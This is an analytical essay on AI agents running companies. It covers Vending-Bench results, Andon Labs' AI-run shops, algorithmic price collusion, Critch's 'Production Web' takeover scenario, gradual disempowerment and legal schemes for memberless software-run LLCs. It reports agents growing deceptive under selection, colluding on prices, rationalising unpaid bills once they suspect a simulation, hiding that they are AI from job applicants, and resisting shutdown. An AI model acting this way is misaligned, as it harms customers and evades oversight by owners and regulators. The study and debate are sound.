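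Of these experiments, this one is the closest to economic selection, because it keeps whatever won and discards the rest, and nobody asked for lies. Each gain in success was modest, but the change in conduct was usually much larger. An increase of 188.6 per cent nearly triples the amount of disinformation, but if the starting level was low, the disinformation can still appear in only a small share of posts.

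The audiences were also language models, and they could not find out later that a product didn't match its description. A company that deceives real buyers may lose them or end up in court. The experiment therefore measures the incentive to deceive when deception has no such consequences. To deter deception in a real market, those consequences would have to outweigh the value of a 6.3 per cent gain in sales.

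### High prices that nobody agreed on

Agents that run competing companies can also harm customers without lying to anyone. Suppose two agents each run a vending machine that sells water. Each makes $100 a day if both charge a high price and $60 if both charge a low one. An agent that cuts its price alone makes $150 that day. But if its rival responds by cutting its price too, and both stay low for five days before returning to the high price, the first agent makes $450 over the six days instead of $600. An agent that has learned this has a reason to keep its price high, and the two then behave like a cartel without sending each other a message.

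Emilio Calvano and three colleagues showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) that simple programs can find this pattern by trial and error. The programs started with no information about the market and could not communicate. They eventually earned profits roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price in response, and then both prices gradually rose again.

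These programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice, more than any real shop could run. Other economists, including Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin, have argued that such high prices can result from programs that stop experimenting too early, not from clever strategy. Customers pay the higher price either way, but prices that come from poor learning might disappear as the programs improve.

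In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had agents based on GPT-4 set prices for long-run profit. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Small changes to the wording of the instructions affected how high the prices went. The agents' written plans often mentioned the danger of a price war, and prices also changed when the researchers varied how much the agents expressed this worry.

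There is also evidence from a real market. Stephanie Assad and her colleagues studied German petrol stations that appeared to have adopted pricing software. Profit margins rose at stations with local competitors but not at those without. Where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them had adopted the software. The researchers inferred adoption from pricing patterns, so their evidence is less direct than an experiment's.

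The Arena agents could email each other, so their cartels were explicit agreements of the kind that competition authorities know how to prosecute. Collusion without communication is harder to prove, and a family of automated companies that run the same software might collude this way especially easily, because each copy could predict how the others would respond. Pricing software that pursued its target well could therefore raise the retained earnings of all the companies in a market at once, which would help them grow at their customers' expense.

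### When the agent recognises the test

Some agents work out that their business isn't real. Fable 5 wrote that it could reasonably skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". If it lied to suppliers because it knew nobody would suffer, the results exaggerate how badly it would behave in a real shop. But it could also behave worse in a real shop, where it might not expect anyone to read every email.

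Claude Fable 5.2, a later model, reacted differently. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report from November on an Andon Labs post, it recalled the research paper behind the benchmark and even remembered that the simulation gives each product a reference price and a measure of how strongly demand responds to price. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for exam questions. It placed only small orders, missed out on wholesale prices and came 12th. Its suspicions were partly correct, because the benchmark does include dishonest suppliers and sudden bankruptcies.

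The simulated customers are also much easier to handle than people. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson told PYMNTS that this was the main reason agents did worse in real shops, where customers could talk to them and created "all of these strange scenarios" (*AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*).

A simulation can show which tricks an agent will think of when it is judged only on its balance, but not how often it would use them on real people or whether they would be profitable where police and suppliers could respond. Vending-Bench also omits most of the harms that make a growth objective worrying at scale, since an agent in it can't pollute a river or lobby a parliament.

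### A shop with a lease and two clerks

Andon Labs has moved on to real businesses. By August 2025 it had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar businesses, which had made more than $14,000 in total sales, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Agents made all the business decisions, while people helped with orders and filled the machines.

In April 2026 the company opened Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco managed by a Claude-based agent called Luna. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a credit card. Luna had to spend less than the $100,000 and turn a profit, although the founders told journalists that they didn't expect the shop to be lucrative. Luna picked the stock, designed the logo, found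 painters, interviewed applicants and hired two people.

Humans signed the store's lease and helped with permits. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) notes that the clerks formally work for Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. If Luna, the AI running the store, cancels a shift, people at the company handle the wages, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report.

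Luna failed to schedule any staff for opening day and ordered too many kinds of scented candle. It didn't always tell applicants that it was an AI. One applicant apologised for not being able to see her face, and Luna answered that it didn't have one. When a reporter from the news site SFGate tried to buy an Olipop, a brand of soda, Luna told him that the shop didn't sell lollipops.

The shop had lost about $13,000 when Bloomberg reported on it, and by September the $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000. SFGate's reporter saw the September figure on screens in the shop, where visitors can see it too, but it hasn't been independently audited. Luna calculated that it needed about $500 a day to break even, half of it for rent. If the rent comes out of Luna's budget, five months of it would account for almost the entire loss. A human shopkeeper with the same lease might also have struggled, but probably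 wouldn't have filled the shelves with products that hardly anyone wanted.

In August, Luna fired one of the clerks for repeatedly being late. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, explains that this took months because the staff handbook Luna had written was no longer in its memory. Luna acted only after people at Andon Labs reminded it. It then recommended a replacement who had missed the first interview. So far the shop offers little evidence of ruthlessness, but Petersson worries that future agents will be less patient, since developers increasingly train them to pursue goals.

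The founders run the shop because they believe AI-run businesses are coming regardless, and they would rather go first while watching everything the agent does. Their reasoning resembles the prediction claim. Their plan differs from the design claim because it depends on people who watch and step in.

Their other businesses have had mixed results. In Stockholm, an agent called Mona got a lease, a budget and full authority over a café. The headline of PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) suggests that the café was doing well after two weeks. Distill Intelligence, a news aggregator, puts Mona's sales at 44,000 Swedish kronor, but sales alone don't show whether the café made a profit. Petersson told Fortune (2026) that agents do better with simpler operations, and that vending machines remain among the best businesses for them.

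### Founding companies is not copying them

*Make Me a Million-Bench*, one of Andon Labs' newer tests, comes closer to the replication half of the growth-and-replication objective. Agents think up their own businesses, launch them on the internet and compete to make the most profit from real customers. Eight of these businesses, including a translation service and one that prints funeral programmes at short notice, together made 11 sales and lost $1,142.

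This tests whether agents can found companies, which a self-replicating company would need to do. But the agents are told to make a profit. They don't copy a company that already works, and the set-up doesn't have successful businesses pass on their methods or objective to new ones. Losses of this size are normal for new businesses, so they are weak evidence about what agents could do with more time and money.

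### People behind the automation

None of the real businesses above is a fully automated company. By late 2026, software handled much of their management, but people still did the production, held legal responsibility and fixed the software's mistakes. A clerk at Andon Market told *IEEE Spectrum* magazine that he was almost running the store himself, with "an AI that has a checklist". He sometimes ignores Luna's orders to check something in the back, because nobody would be left to watch the shop. Luna also kept mistaking a built-in electrical cover on the floor for a loose coaster and asking him to remove it.

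Companies that sell automation make grander claims about it. Andon Labs now offers Pion, an agent "designed to run any company fully autonomously", which was still a research preview with a waiting list in September. In November, the Chinese robot maker Agibot had six robots staff a convenience store for 24 hours, stocking shelves and preparing food, according to Vending Times' *Agibot puts six robots through 24-hour convenience store test* (2026). The test was a step towards automating clerks' work, but it was short and the manufacturer ran it. Viewers of a livestream can't tell whether somebody off camera is steering the robots or standing by to repair them.

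A company that claims to be automated may secretly rely on human workers. In 2025, American prosecutors charged the founder of nate, a shopping app, with defrauding investors. The company had claimed that the app used AI to complete purchases on other websites. Prosecutors alleged that its automation rate was effectively zero and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines entered the orders by hand.

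## Customers, owners and lenders as checks on an automated company

Customers, owners and lenders can all punish a company, but each sees only part of what it does. A shopper using nate could see whether an order arrived, but not whether a person or software had entered it. The investors had far more at stake, yet according to prosecutors they relied on the founder's false claims.

Someone who defends the design claim might still rely on customers, owners and lenders. If a company stops serving people, its customers leave, its shareholders sell and its bank stops lending, so perhaps nobody needs to set its goals. This defence works only if these people notice when the company stops serving people, and if the company still needs them.

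### What customers notice

A customer of the battery company knows the price before she buys and finds out later how well the battery works. If it dies after a month, she can switch to another brand and warn her friends. She can do this without understanding the company's software, as long as the company has a rival and the fault shows up soon enough.

A customer has less reason to leave a company over harm to other people than over harm to herself. If a battery factory saves £3 per battery by emptying its waste into a river, she gets a cheaper battery while people downstream get dirty water. Some customers do care about such harm. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) lists boycotts and strikes among the ways people deliberately steer the economy. A company without workers can't face a strike, so more depends on boycotts.

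A boycott hurts the company only if people buy a large part of what it sells. Suppose a third of its human customers refuse to buy. If people account for 70 per cent of sales, the company loses about 23 per cent of its revenue. If they account for 5 per cent, it loses less than 2 per cent.

Automated buyers can also refuse to buy, and they might test a battery more carefully than a person would. A trucking company's software has a reason to reject batteries that catch fire in the company's trucks, but no reason to avoid a battery factory that pollutes a river, unless somebody included pollution in its objective.

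### What owners can find out

Shareholders have more power than customers, since they can replace the directors or the software. But they mostly see accounts, a share price and whatever management tells them. Dwarkesh Patel expects automation to widen the gap between what management knows and what shareholders can see. He imagines Google spending $100 billion a year on computing for an AI chief executive, which simulates three years of competition before it buys a rival company and then considers 1,000 alternative strategies. No shareholder could repeat that analysis to check whether the purchase was wise.

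Owners already cope with a milder version of this problem by judging executives on results. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Branwen argues that there may be no better way to pay chief executives than by share price, because no simple set of rules covers the job. This method rewards luck as well as skill, and it works badly when a company earns steady profits from a risk that hasn't yet caused a loss.

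Owners could also get help from their own AI systems. The AI researcher Tom Davidson expects this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, where he compares such systems to the venture capitalists who invest other people's money today. An AI adviser would be much better than most shareholders at reading accounts, but it could still analyze only what the company disclosed. Shareholders could demand full access to the company's records, unless the company owned all its own shares.

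### A fast score and a slow test

Lenders watch whether a company pays on time. If it doesn't, they can refuse new loans, seize assets or push it into bankruptcy. Branwen sees bankruptcy as a slow external check that limits how far a company's faster internal objectives can go wrong.

He illustrates the difference with DeepMind's programs for playing capture the flag in the video game *Quake*. The aim is to win, but a match produces only one result for thousands of moves, so learning from wins and losses alone is extremely slow. The programs therefore learned mostly from points they earned during the match, which was faster. But a program could collect many points while its team lost, so the researchers trained 30 programs at once and regularly replaced the weaker ones with altered copies of the better ones. The alterations included how each program valued points, which allowed the match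 results to correct valuations that didn't help a team win.

Companies work in a similar way. Software might optimize for daily users or batteries shipped, and measure within hours whether a change helped. The outer test is whether the company stays solvent. Branwen compares this to a single yes or no covering billions of decisions, so creditors who close a company may never learn which decision ruined it. But even clever management can't change the fact that a company has run out of money. Patel relies on this when he says that profits and losses will keep the plans of giant automated companies realistic.

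The outer test can take a very long time. Branwen gives the example of the retailer Sears, which took decades to fail, and quotes the historian Thomas Carlyle, who said that almost any falsehood could last if its owner had a magic purse that never emptied. A company that keeps all its earnings builds up reserves that can delay its failure in the same way. If it can also pay for its own expansion, it doesn't need loans, so lenders can't restrain it by refusing them.

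Lenders can also wrongly judge a sound company to be failing. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, recalls the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it is about to fail and all withdraw their money.

Even a perfect judgement of solvency wouldn't measure benefit to people. Here are two invented battery factories, each with the same loan:

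| | Yearly profit before interest | Interest | Harm to people downstream | Profit divided by interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polluting factory | £12m | £5m | £20m | 2.4 |
| Clean factory | £8m | £5m | 0 | 1.6 |

A lender who only wants her money back should prefer the polluting factory. Its profit could halve and still cover the interest, while the clean factory's couldn't. But if we count profit as a benefit and ignore what customers gain, the polluting factory makes people £8 million worse off each year and the clean one makes them £8 million better off.

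Human lenders and insurers might consider more than repayment, but there may be too few of them. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to end up with people deciding what machines should do, machines doing it, and a shrinking, overstretched group of people answering for the results.

Branwen calls the outer test "ground truth", and it is a reliable measure of whether somebody will pay enough to cover a company's costs. If the buyers are consumers, passing the test is also some evidence of what people want, but a company whose buyers are other automated companies could pass it every year without benefiting anyone.

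### Where the chain of buyers begins

In his Slate Star Codex post, Alexander argues that demand for a company's products should always trace back to people. In a world with people but no companies, the first company would have to sell to people. A second company could sell to the first, but the first would buy only what helped it serve people. However many companies followed, each would exist because of some human demand. He applies the same reasoning to investment, and calls humans the "stockholders of last resort".

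If he is right, customers influence more companies than the boycott example suggests. When people stop buying electric cars, carmakers order fewer batteries, the battery company orders less lithium, and a mine closes a shaft, even if the mine's software has no information about cars.

Alexander's worry about small deviations identifies the main weakness in this argument. The effect of these deviations depends on whether they are in the same direction. Suppose there are 100 layers of companies, and each layer's aim is one degree off from what the next layer needs. If the errors are random, they mostly cancel out, and the total is typically about 10 degrees. If they are all in the same direction, the total is 100 degrees, which is more than a right angle, so extra output at the far end would slightly harm the people it was meant to serve.

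The errors of companies with unrelated quirks are closer to random, but those of companies that share a growth objective may be more likely to add up, since each company has a reason to sell its customers more than they need. Buyers will correct errors they notice, such as batteries that don't fit, so errors add up only when the next buyer can't see them or doesn't mind them.

People could also create a source of demand other than human wants. Alexander imagines a philanthropist who sets up an automated charity with a fixed preference for spending on mathematical research. If the charity holds 0.1 per cent of the money, it directs about 0.1 per cent of demand, and the economy still overwhelmingly serves people. A company with the growth-and-replication objective instead spends its money on getting more, so its share of demand could keep rising as the human share of ownership shrinks.

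### The Production Web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch described how people could lose all these checks without any single company being responsible. His "Production Web" story begins with software that analyses a company's messages and cash flows and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can also direct their staff and help settle conflicts. Companies that make little use of it fall behind, so nearly every industry adopts it.

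The most automated companies negotiate fastest, and they start to trade mainly with each other. They include mines, builders, utilities, and factories whose robots can make almost anything. Soon they can operate without buying anything from outside the group. One of them develops engineering software that also improves the management software. Within a few years, most of the companies have replaced all their workers and given them generous retirement packages.

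At first, people benefit greatly because the companies sell them huge quantities of cheap goods. Each company roughly aims to maximise production in its industry, but its real objective is encoded in a vast set of numbers that nobody can interpret. Banks are too slow for these companies, so they switch to digital currencies, and auditors lose the paper trail. Board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely keeping them happy. Lawyers can't make a case against the companies because competition law focuses on harm to consumers, and consumers are getting low prices.

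By the time everyone agrees that something is badly wrong, people depend on the companies for basic needs, and the companies' sites are too well defended to shut down. The companies no longer have to please anyone, so less and less of what they do benefits people. Eventually they use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't, and humanity dies out.

Critch also tells versions with the events in a different order. In one, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up, and governments demand regular reports on how each company's spending benefits society. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries either relax theirs too or lose importance. Shutting the companies down would mean a civil war against them and the people who rely on them.

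The ending is the same in each version because competition keeps rewarding faster production. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and he catches up, so it may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to hold one person back. Critch doubts that fixing or closing individual companies would be enough, and wants people to reduce the competitive pressure as well. His versions suggest that the order of events may not matter much, but they don't establish how likely the ending is. In a later discussion, he put the chance of something like it this century at 10 per cent or more.

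### Would obedient software let this happen?

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that the story works only if the companies' software is badly misaligned, meaning it doesn't do what its owners want. A company with obedient software would also automate, trade and reinvest as efficiently as possible. But it would hand over its profits when shareholders asked for them, and if food or oxygen ran short, it would work hard to get more. Its automated chief executive would warn the board about what was likely to happen. Christiano asked how the machines would lose the aim of benefiting shareholders if they all started with it.

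He also thought competition was too weak to force owners to give up their values. By his estimate, if everyone else saved 99 per cent of their income and one person saved 95 per cent, that person's share of wealth would fall by only about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. (If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, the fall is closer to a third.)

Critch answered that boards could give up control a little at a time. At first, the automated chief executive consults the board regularly, but these meetings make the company slower than its rivals, so the board tells the software to skip more of them. The software may warn that it will make more decisions the board dislikes, but the board accepts this. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they can't agree to stop together, partly because competition law restricts such agreements. Critch added that treating almost perfect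 alignment as perfect is unsafe, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero.

Christiano replied that software is plainly misaligned if it keeps the board happy while drifting from what the board really wants. He and Critch were therefore disagreeing partly about the word "misaligned", but they may also have disagreed about how much work the consultations would take. One reader suggested that if a small team could check the software in a few days, it was probably only slightly misaligned, as Critch thought. If checking the software took a large part of the effort needed to train it, Christiano's description would fit better. Another reader pointed out that a handful of governments control a large part of the world's economy and could slow down if their own AI advisers warned them of extinction.

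This dispute matters less if people deliberately design companies to grow and replicate. Christiano thinks an obedient company is safe because it still aims to benefit its shareholders. If its aim is growth and replication instead, the software can follow the company's charter perfectly and still behave like a company in the Production Web.

### Losing influence gradually

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument from companies to culture and government. They think these systems serve people fairly well today partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems depend on people's work. A government that needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials has a reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and reasonably cooperative. This dependence is easy to overlook because no government has ever been able to do without people.

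In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and about 60 per cent pays for labour. If AI replaces most workers, people lose wages and therefore influence as customers. A government that gets its money from taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. The companies can use their wealth to influence politics and culture, which helps them become richer.

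Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more severe outcome. In relative disempowerment, people may live comfortably, but most economic activity has nothing to do with them. In absolute disempowerment, people can't afford necessities in a booming economy, because machines outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people in that position could end up like cattle on an industrial farm, dependent on systems they neither understand nor control.

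Davidson is not convinced that everyone would lose power. People would lose their wages, but some would still own the companies and receive income from capital. If AI systems earned money, governments could tax it. He thinks the likely danger is either misaligned AI or a small elite that owns nearly everything. He guesses that a future in which all humans lose power even though AI does what people want is about a tenth as likely as either of those. Because the process is gradual, he also expects people to have time to understand it and respond.

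Kulveit replied that property is only as secure as the state that protects it, and that people may not control income held in their name. He gave the example of His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, which collects money in the name of a king who now has little say in how the government spends it. Another reader objected that one English king was beheaded and another overthrown, so kings didn't lose their power quietly and gradually. Ordinary people may also struggle to buy shares in the right companies. Another participant noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time.

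Jedlička objects more broadly that, in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, feedback only makes things worse and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. He expects people to organise, resist and perhaps fight over AI, which could slow the process, reverse it or send it in an unexpected direction. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper that defends AI-run corporations, likewise argues that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI.

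These are good reasons to doubt that people will lose all influence. But taxes, votes and protests are ways for people to correct what companies do, so they don't support the claim that companies can be left alone.

### Producing what people buy

A fully automated economy could pursue McAllester's objective instead of growth, maximising what people consume, weighted by market price. Suppose mines supply a fixed amount of lithium, which nobody wants for its own sake. A scooter needs 2 kilograms and sells for £600, while a home battery needs 5 kilograms and sells for £1,000. Ignoring other costs, a kilogram of lithium earns £300 in scooters and £200 in batteries, so the economy should make more scooters and fewer batteries.

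As scooters become more common, their price falls, and batteries become scarcer and more expensive. Once scooters sell for £500 and batteries for £1,250, a kilogram of lithium earns £250 in either product, which is its shadow price, and moving more lithium between them gains nothing. A recycling machine that uses 4 kilograms of lithium and recovers 5 over its lifetime is worth building, because it turns £1,000 of lithium into £1,250. If it recovered only 3 kilograms, it would waste £250.

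This is a small example of Kantorovich's result, since a central planner and profit-seeking companies would both choose these quantities. In theory, this also solves the problem of Alexander's hundred layers, because shadow prices transmit what people want back to the mine without loss. However, McAllester's condition only rules out improvements from small changes. A completely different arrangement might be much better, and software that made only small improvements might never find it. Prices also change as production changes, so the software would have to keep measuring them.

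Anyone who programs this objective would have to define "maximise" carefully. Suppose people pay £1 a litre when 100 litres of water are on sale, but £3 a litre when only 50 are. Halving the supply raises their total spending from £100 to £150, so software that maximised spending would create a shortage. McAllester's condition avoids this by valuing each small change at current prices, so a litre less always counts as a loss.

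### Whose purchases, and what they leave out

McAllester suggests that purchases are votes. If so, a person with £9,100 to spend has 91 per cent of the votes when nine others have £100 each. Giving all ten people £1,000 would give them equal votes, although McAllester notes that people in poor health may have greater needs. He leaves such questions of fairness aside. In an economy without wages, somebody has to provide the basic income, and Kulveit and colleagues worry that governments will have less reason to do so.

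Companies can also change what people want. Suppose a company sells 1,000 batteries at £50 each. It then uses £5,000 worth of computing to persuade people, falsely, that the batteries relieve back pain, and the price rises to £60. The measured value of consumption rises by £10,000, but the batteries are the same. Kulveit argues that if AI produces most of a society's culture, it will largely determine what consumers prefer. Davidson thinks people will correct some of this themselves, because those harmed by AI content will visibly do badly and others will copy people who are doing well. That seems plausible for obvious harms such as addiction, but less so for harms that take decades to appear.

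Pollution is a problem for this objective too, because nobody buys or sells a clean river. The battery factory that saves £3 per battery by dumping its waste would keep doing so, even if each battery caused £8 of damage downstream. The government could charge for dumping without setting the charge exactly, since anything above £3 per battery would make it cheaper to deal with the waste properly. But somebody first has to discover that the waste is harmful, and people who haven't been born yet can't bid for clean water.

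## Directors, ownership and liability in law

A government that charges a battery company for dumping waste needs someone to hold responsible if the company doesn't pay. A court can fine the company and seize its property because the company is a legal person, but it can't imprison the company or question it under oath about the dumping. For imprisonment and testimony, legal systems rely on the people who run and own companies, and some places demand more of them than others.

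### Who has to be human

Under the statutes of Delaware, where many large American companies register, and of Britain and Germany, the main requirements are as follows:

| | Delaware corporation | British company | German stock corporation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors | All must be human | At least one must be human | All members of the management board must be human |
| Main duty | Loyalty and care towards the company and its shareholders | Promote the company's success for its shareholders, with regard to employees, the environment and others | Act in the company's best interests |
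| Can another company own all the shares? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Owners the state asks about | None | People with more than 25% | People with more than 25% |

Delaware's rule on directors may be less strict than it looks, because the same statute says that a board manages the company unless the charter provides otherwise. Armour and Eidenmüller (2020), in *Self-Driving Corporations?*, point out that on one reading, founders can use the charter to do without a board. They also found that the Cayman Islands did not require any director to be human.

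Britain has recently tightened its rules on identifying the people behind companies, while the United States has loosened its own. Since November 2025, new directors of British companies have had to verify their identity, and existing directors got a year to do the same. In the United States, Congress passed a law in 2021 that made most small companies tell the Treasury who owned them, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the country. Delaware's company law reform that month covered conflicts of interest and shareholders' access to records, but did not change who may be a director.

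In 2014, a Hong Kong venture capital firm announced that it had appointed a program called Vital to its board, although Vital was legally only an observer.

Directors must also supervise the company. A Delaware court held in 1996 that a board needs a reporting system that would alert it to lawbreaking, although directors are liable only if they fail so badly that they can't have been acting in good faith. Armour and Eidenmüller expect this duty to become more demanding as companies automate, because directors will have to understand the data and software behind decisions. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* predicts that directors will have to supervise less. Once tax software is better than human specialists, for instance, they might only have to check that it is up to date, just as nobody checks a pocket calculator's results by hand. That seems reasonable for tax returns, which have right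 answers, but less convincing for a decision about how much fire risk to accept.

### A company with no members

An American limited liability company, or LLC, is more flexible than a corporation. Its owners, called members, can write most of its internal rules themselves in a private operating agreement. The law professor Shawn Bayern saw that this could give software a legal identity. He first proposed an LLC with no members in an essay on Bitcoin, Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*. A later essay, Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, sets out four steps:

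1. A founder forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC does whatever a certain program decides.
3. The founder transfers the program, and any equipment it needs, to the LLC.
4. The founder leaves.

The program can now own property and sign contracts through the LLC, and no member can overrule it. It doesn't have to be intelligent, but it needs a way to hire a lawyer, because a company that ignores a lawsuit can lose by default. The founder could pay a lawyer in advance.

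Matthew Scherer, Bayern's main critic, thinks courts would not let the company survive the fourth step. New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons" and refers to a manager as "him or her". Bayern replies that a definition can't override the statute's rules on when an LLC ends. The pronouns are also weak evidence, since companies have managed other companies in New York for decades.

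The rules on when an LLC ends are a more serious obstacle. Under a model law that several states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. New York allows 180 days or another period specified in the operating agreement, which Bayern thinks could be much longer. According to *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, it is uncertain whether an LLC without members could lawfully continue after the 90 days.

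Bayern's second method avoids this problem. The founder forms two LLCs, makes each the only member of the other, and leaves both. Each company then has a member, but no human is a member of either. LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, doubts that the statutes allow LLCs without members but accepts that this pair would work. The method wouldn't work with two ordinary British companies, because a subsidiary can't own shares in its parent.

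A founder could even keep many human members but leave them powerless. Bayern imagines 1,000 strangers who each receive a small payment to join. The operating agreement requires 990 of them to approve any change, and the founder pays 20 to promise always to vote no. At most 980 members could then vote for a change, so the program stays in charge.

Nobody seems to have documented a real company that has no members and is run by software. This is fairly weak evidence that none exists, because operating agreements are private and most American states don't ask who a company's members are. It also means Bayern's reading of the law remains largely untested. He points out that lawyers once regarded single-owner companies as a loophole, and that such companies are now common.

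Only one state needs to accept Bayern's argument, because American states generally let the law of the state where a company was formed govern its internal affairs. However, a memberless battery company would still have to obey pollution laws wherever it operated, and a state could ask a court to dissolve it.

### LoPucki's warning

The law professor Lynn LoPucki thinks companies like Bayern's would make artificial intelligence much more dangerous. He calls a company an "algorithmic entity" if a program makes its decisions without human involvement and the creator can no longer modify the program. A program on its own is property, but one that controls a company can open accounts, hire people and fund political campaigns while hiding that it is a program.

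LoPucki expects such companies to do best at crime, because they are hard to catch and impossible to punish. He mentions one commentator's suggestion of an automated agency that matches assassins with customers. He gives four reasons why the law can't easily prevent this:

- Programs can lawfully control most types of company in most countries.
- A company can quickly move to a country with different rules.
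- Governments, especially in the United States, often can't find out who controls the companies they register.
- Governments compete to register companies, so a strict one loses business to the others.

Registering companies can be very lucrative for a state. In 2004, filing fees and company taxes provided 27 per cent of Delaware's budget. LoPucki thought an American law on company ownership had little chance of passing. It did pass, but the Treasury's later exemption suggests he was right that such reforms are fragile.

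In LoPucki's account, founders set the objective before launch and then give up control, as the design claim requires. Some founders have good motives. For example, a donor might trust a program to follow her instructions more faithfully than a charity would, since charities sometimes spend gifts on other things. These companies could also multiply legally. LoPucki cites Bayern, who compares legal personhood to fire because anyone who has it can pass it on.

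How soon this becomes dangerous depends on whether software can run a business. LoPucki wrote in 2018 that, according to most commentators, programs as sophisticated as those that had beaten the best human Go players could run a business profitably. An AI agent was still running a gift shop in San Francisco at a loss in 2026, which suggests that this view was too optimistic. Crime might require fewer of the skills that the agent lacked, but LoPucki gives no example of a criminal company without people.

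### Why automation may begin in subsidiaries

Armour and Eidenmüller cite talk of a threat to humanity as an example of hyperbole. They expect full automation to begin with subsidiaries that do one narrow job, such as holding a bundle of loans or operating a single self-driving taxi. Software can manage such a company if it is very good at the few decisions the company needs, even if it doesn't match people in most respects. Putting each taxi in its own subsidiary also lets the parent company see exactly what each one earns and limits the parent's losses if something goes wrong.

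This limit can leave accident victims without compensation. Suppose a fleet has 100 taxis worth £40,000 each, and one causes an accident with damages of £2 million. If one company owns the fleet, it has £4 million and can pay in full. If each taxi is its own company, the victims get £40,000, or 2 per cent of what the court awarded. This problem already exists, but today managers who take reckless risks may be personally liable. A subsidiary run by software has no such manager. The parent's investors can still hold the parent's directors responsible for setting up the subsidiary badly, but that doesn't help people outside the group.

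Company law has mostly tried to stop managers from serving themselves at shareholders' expense. Armour and Eidenmüller argue that software will make this less important, because it has no interests of its own and rigidly pursues the goal it is given. (Experiments in which AI agents resisted shutdown suggest that this is too simple.) The main legal question then becomes which goal the software should have. German directors can work under a vague duty to act in "the best interests of the company", but a programmer has to decide how much the share price matters, over what period, and which aims take priority when they conflict. Armour and Eidenmüller ask whether we would want an automated company to run a nuclear power station mainly to raise its share price in the short term.

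Armour and Eidenmüller propose that legislators define a range of permissible objectives. Founders would declare that their company's objective is within that range, and the authorities would close the company if its objective moved outside it. Registrars wouldn't judge each company's social value, since Armour and Eidenmüller think that would be unpredictable and could deter good investments. A legislature would have to decide whether "grow and replicate" is a permissible objective. People would still help set goals, but as lawmakers who rule out only the worst ones.

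Even a company with an acceptable goal can break the law. Armour and Eidenmüller would make it strictly liable for unlawful harm that its software causes, so victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness. The company decides how to use the software and profits from it, so it can usually prevent such harm more cheaply than anyone else. They would hold it liable even if nobody could have detected the flaw at the time. They admit that strict liability could discourage innovation.

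### Who owns what the software earns?

If software founds a company without being told to, it may be unclear who owns the company. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* describes a hypothetical company, Parent, whose software looks for inventions that would link existing patents. Parent tells the software to make a profit. Without telling anyone, the software founds a second company, Orphan, and sells medical diagnostic software based on inventions it never reported. American law probably doesn't allow this today, so the paper assumes that the law has changed.

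The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that nobody owns AI systems that other AI systems create on their own initiative. If so, they might pay no tax and undercut businesses that do. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* proposes that such a system should belong to the owner of the AI that created it, under an old principle called accession, by which the owner of a cow also owns its calf. The new system would not exist without that owner's investment, and owners would invest less if they couldn't keep the proceeds. Courts could also hold the owner strictly liable for its software's acts, even if it couldn't have foreseen that the new system would exist.

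Accession works only if somebody can trace the software to its creator. If nobody can, but the software runs on a firm's private servers, the paper proposes giving it to that firm. If it runs on rented cloud servers, the first person to break its encryption and take control would own it, much as a hunter owns a wild animal she catches. The government could pay a bounty if the software is harmful or worth less than it would cost to capture. Declaring it government property wouldn't achieve much, because the government would still have to capture it and would have no competitors pushing it to act quickly.

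These rules would make it hard for a company with the growth-and-replication objective to stay independent. Whoever became its owner could rewrite the objective or shut the company down. But someone looking for such companies to take over would probably ignore one that owed more than it was worth, even though its victims would then most need somebody to compensate them.

### A copy abroad

Suppose a British battery company has one human director, and its software follows the growth-and-replication objective. The software founds a copy of the company, registers it in a country that accepts companies run by software, and builds its factory in another. A fire at the factory destroys the surrounding neighbourhood and causes £80 million of damage. The copy has £20 million left but owes £12 million to a bank with first claim on its assets. If the neighbours are the only other creditors, they share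 £8 million and get 10p for every pound they lost.

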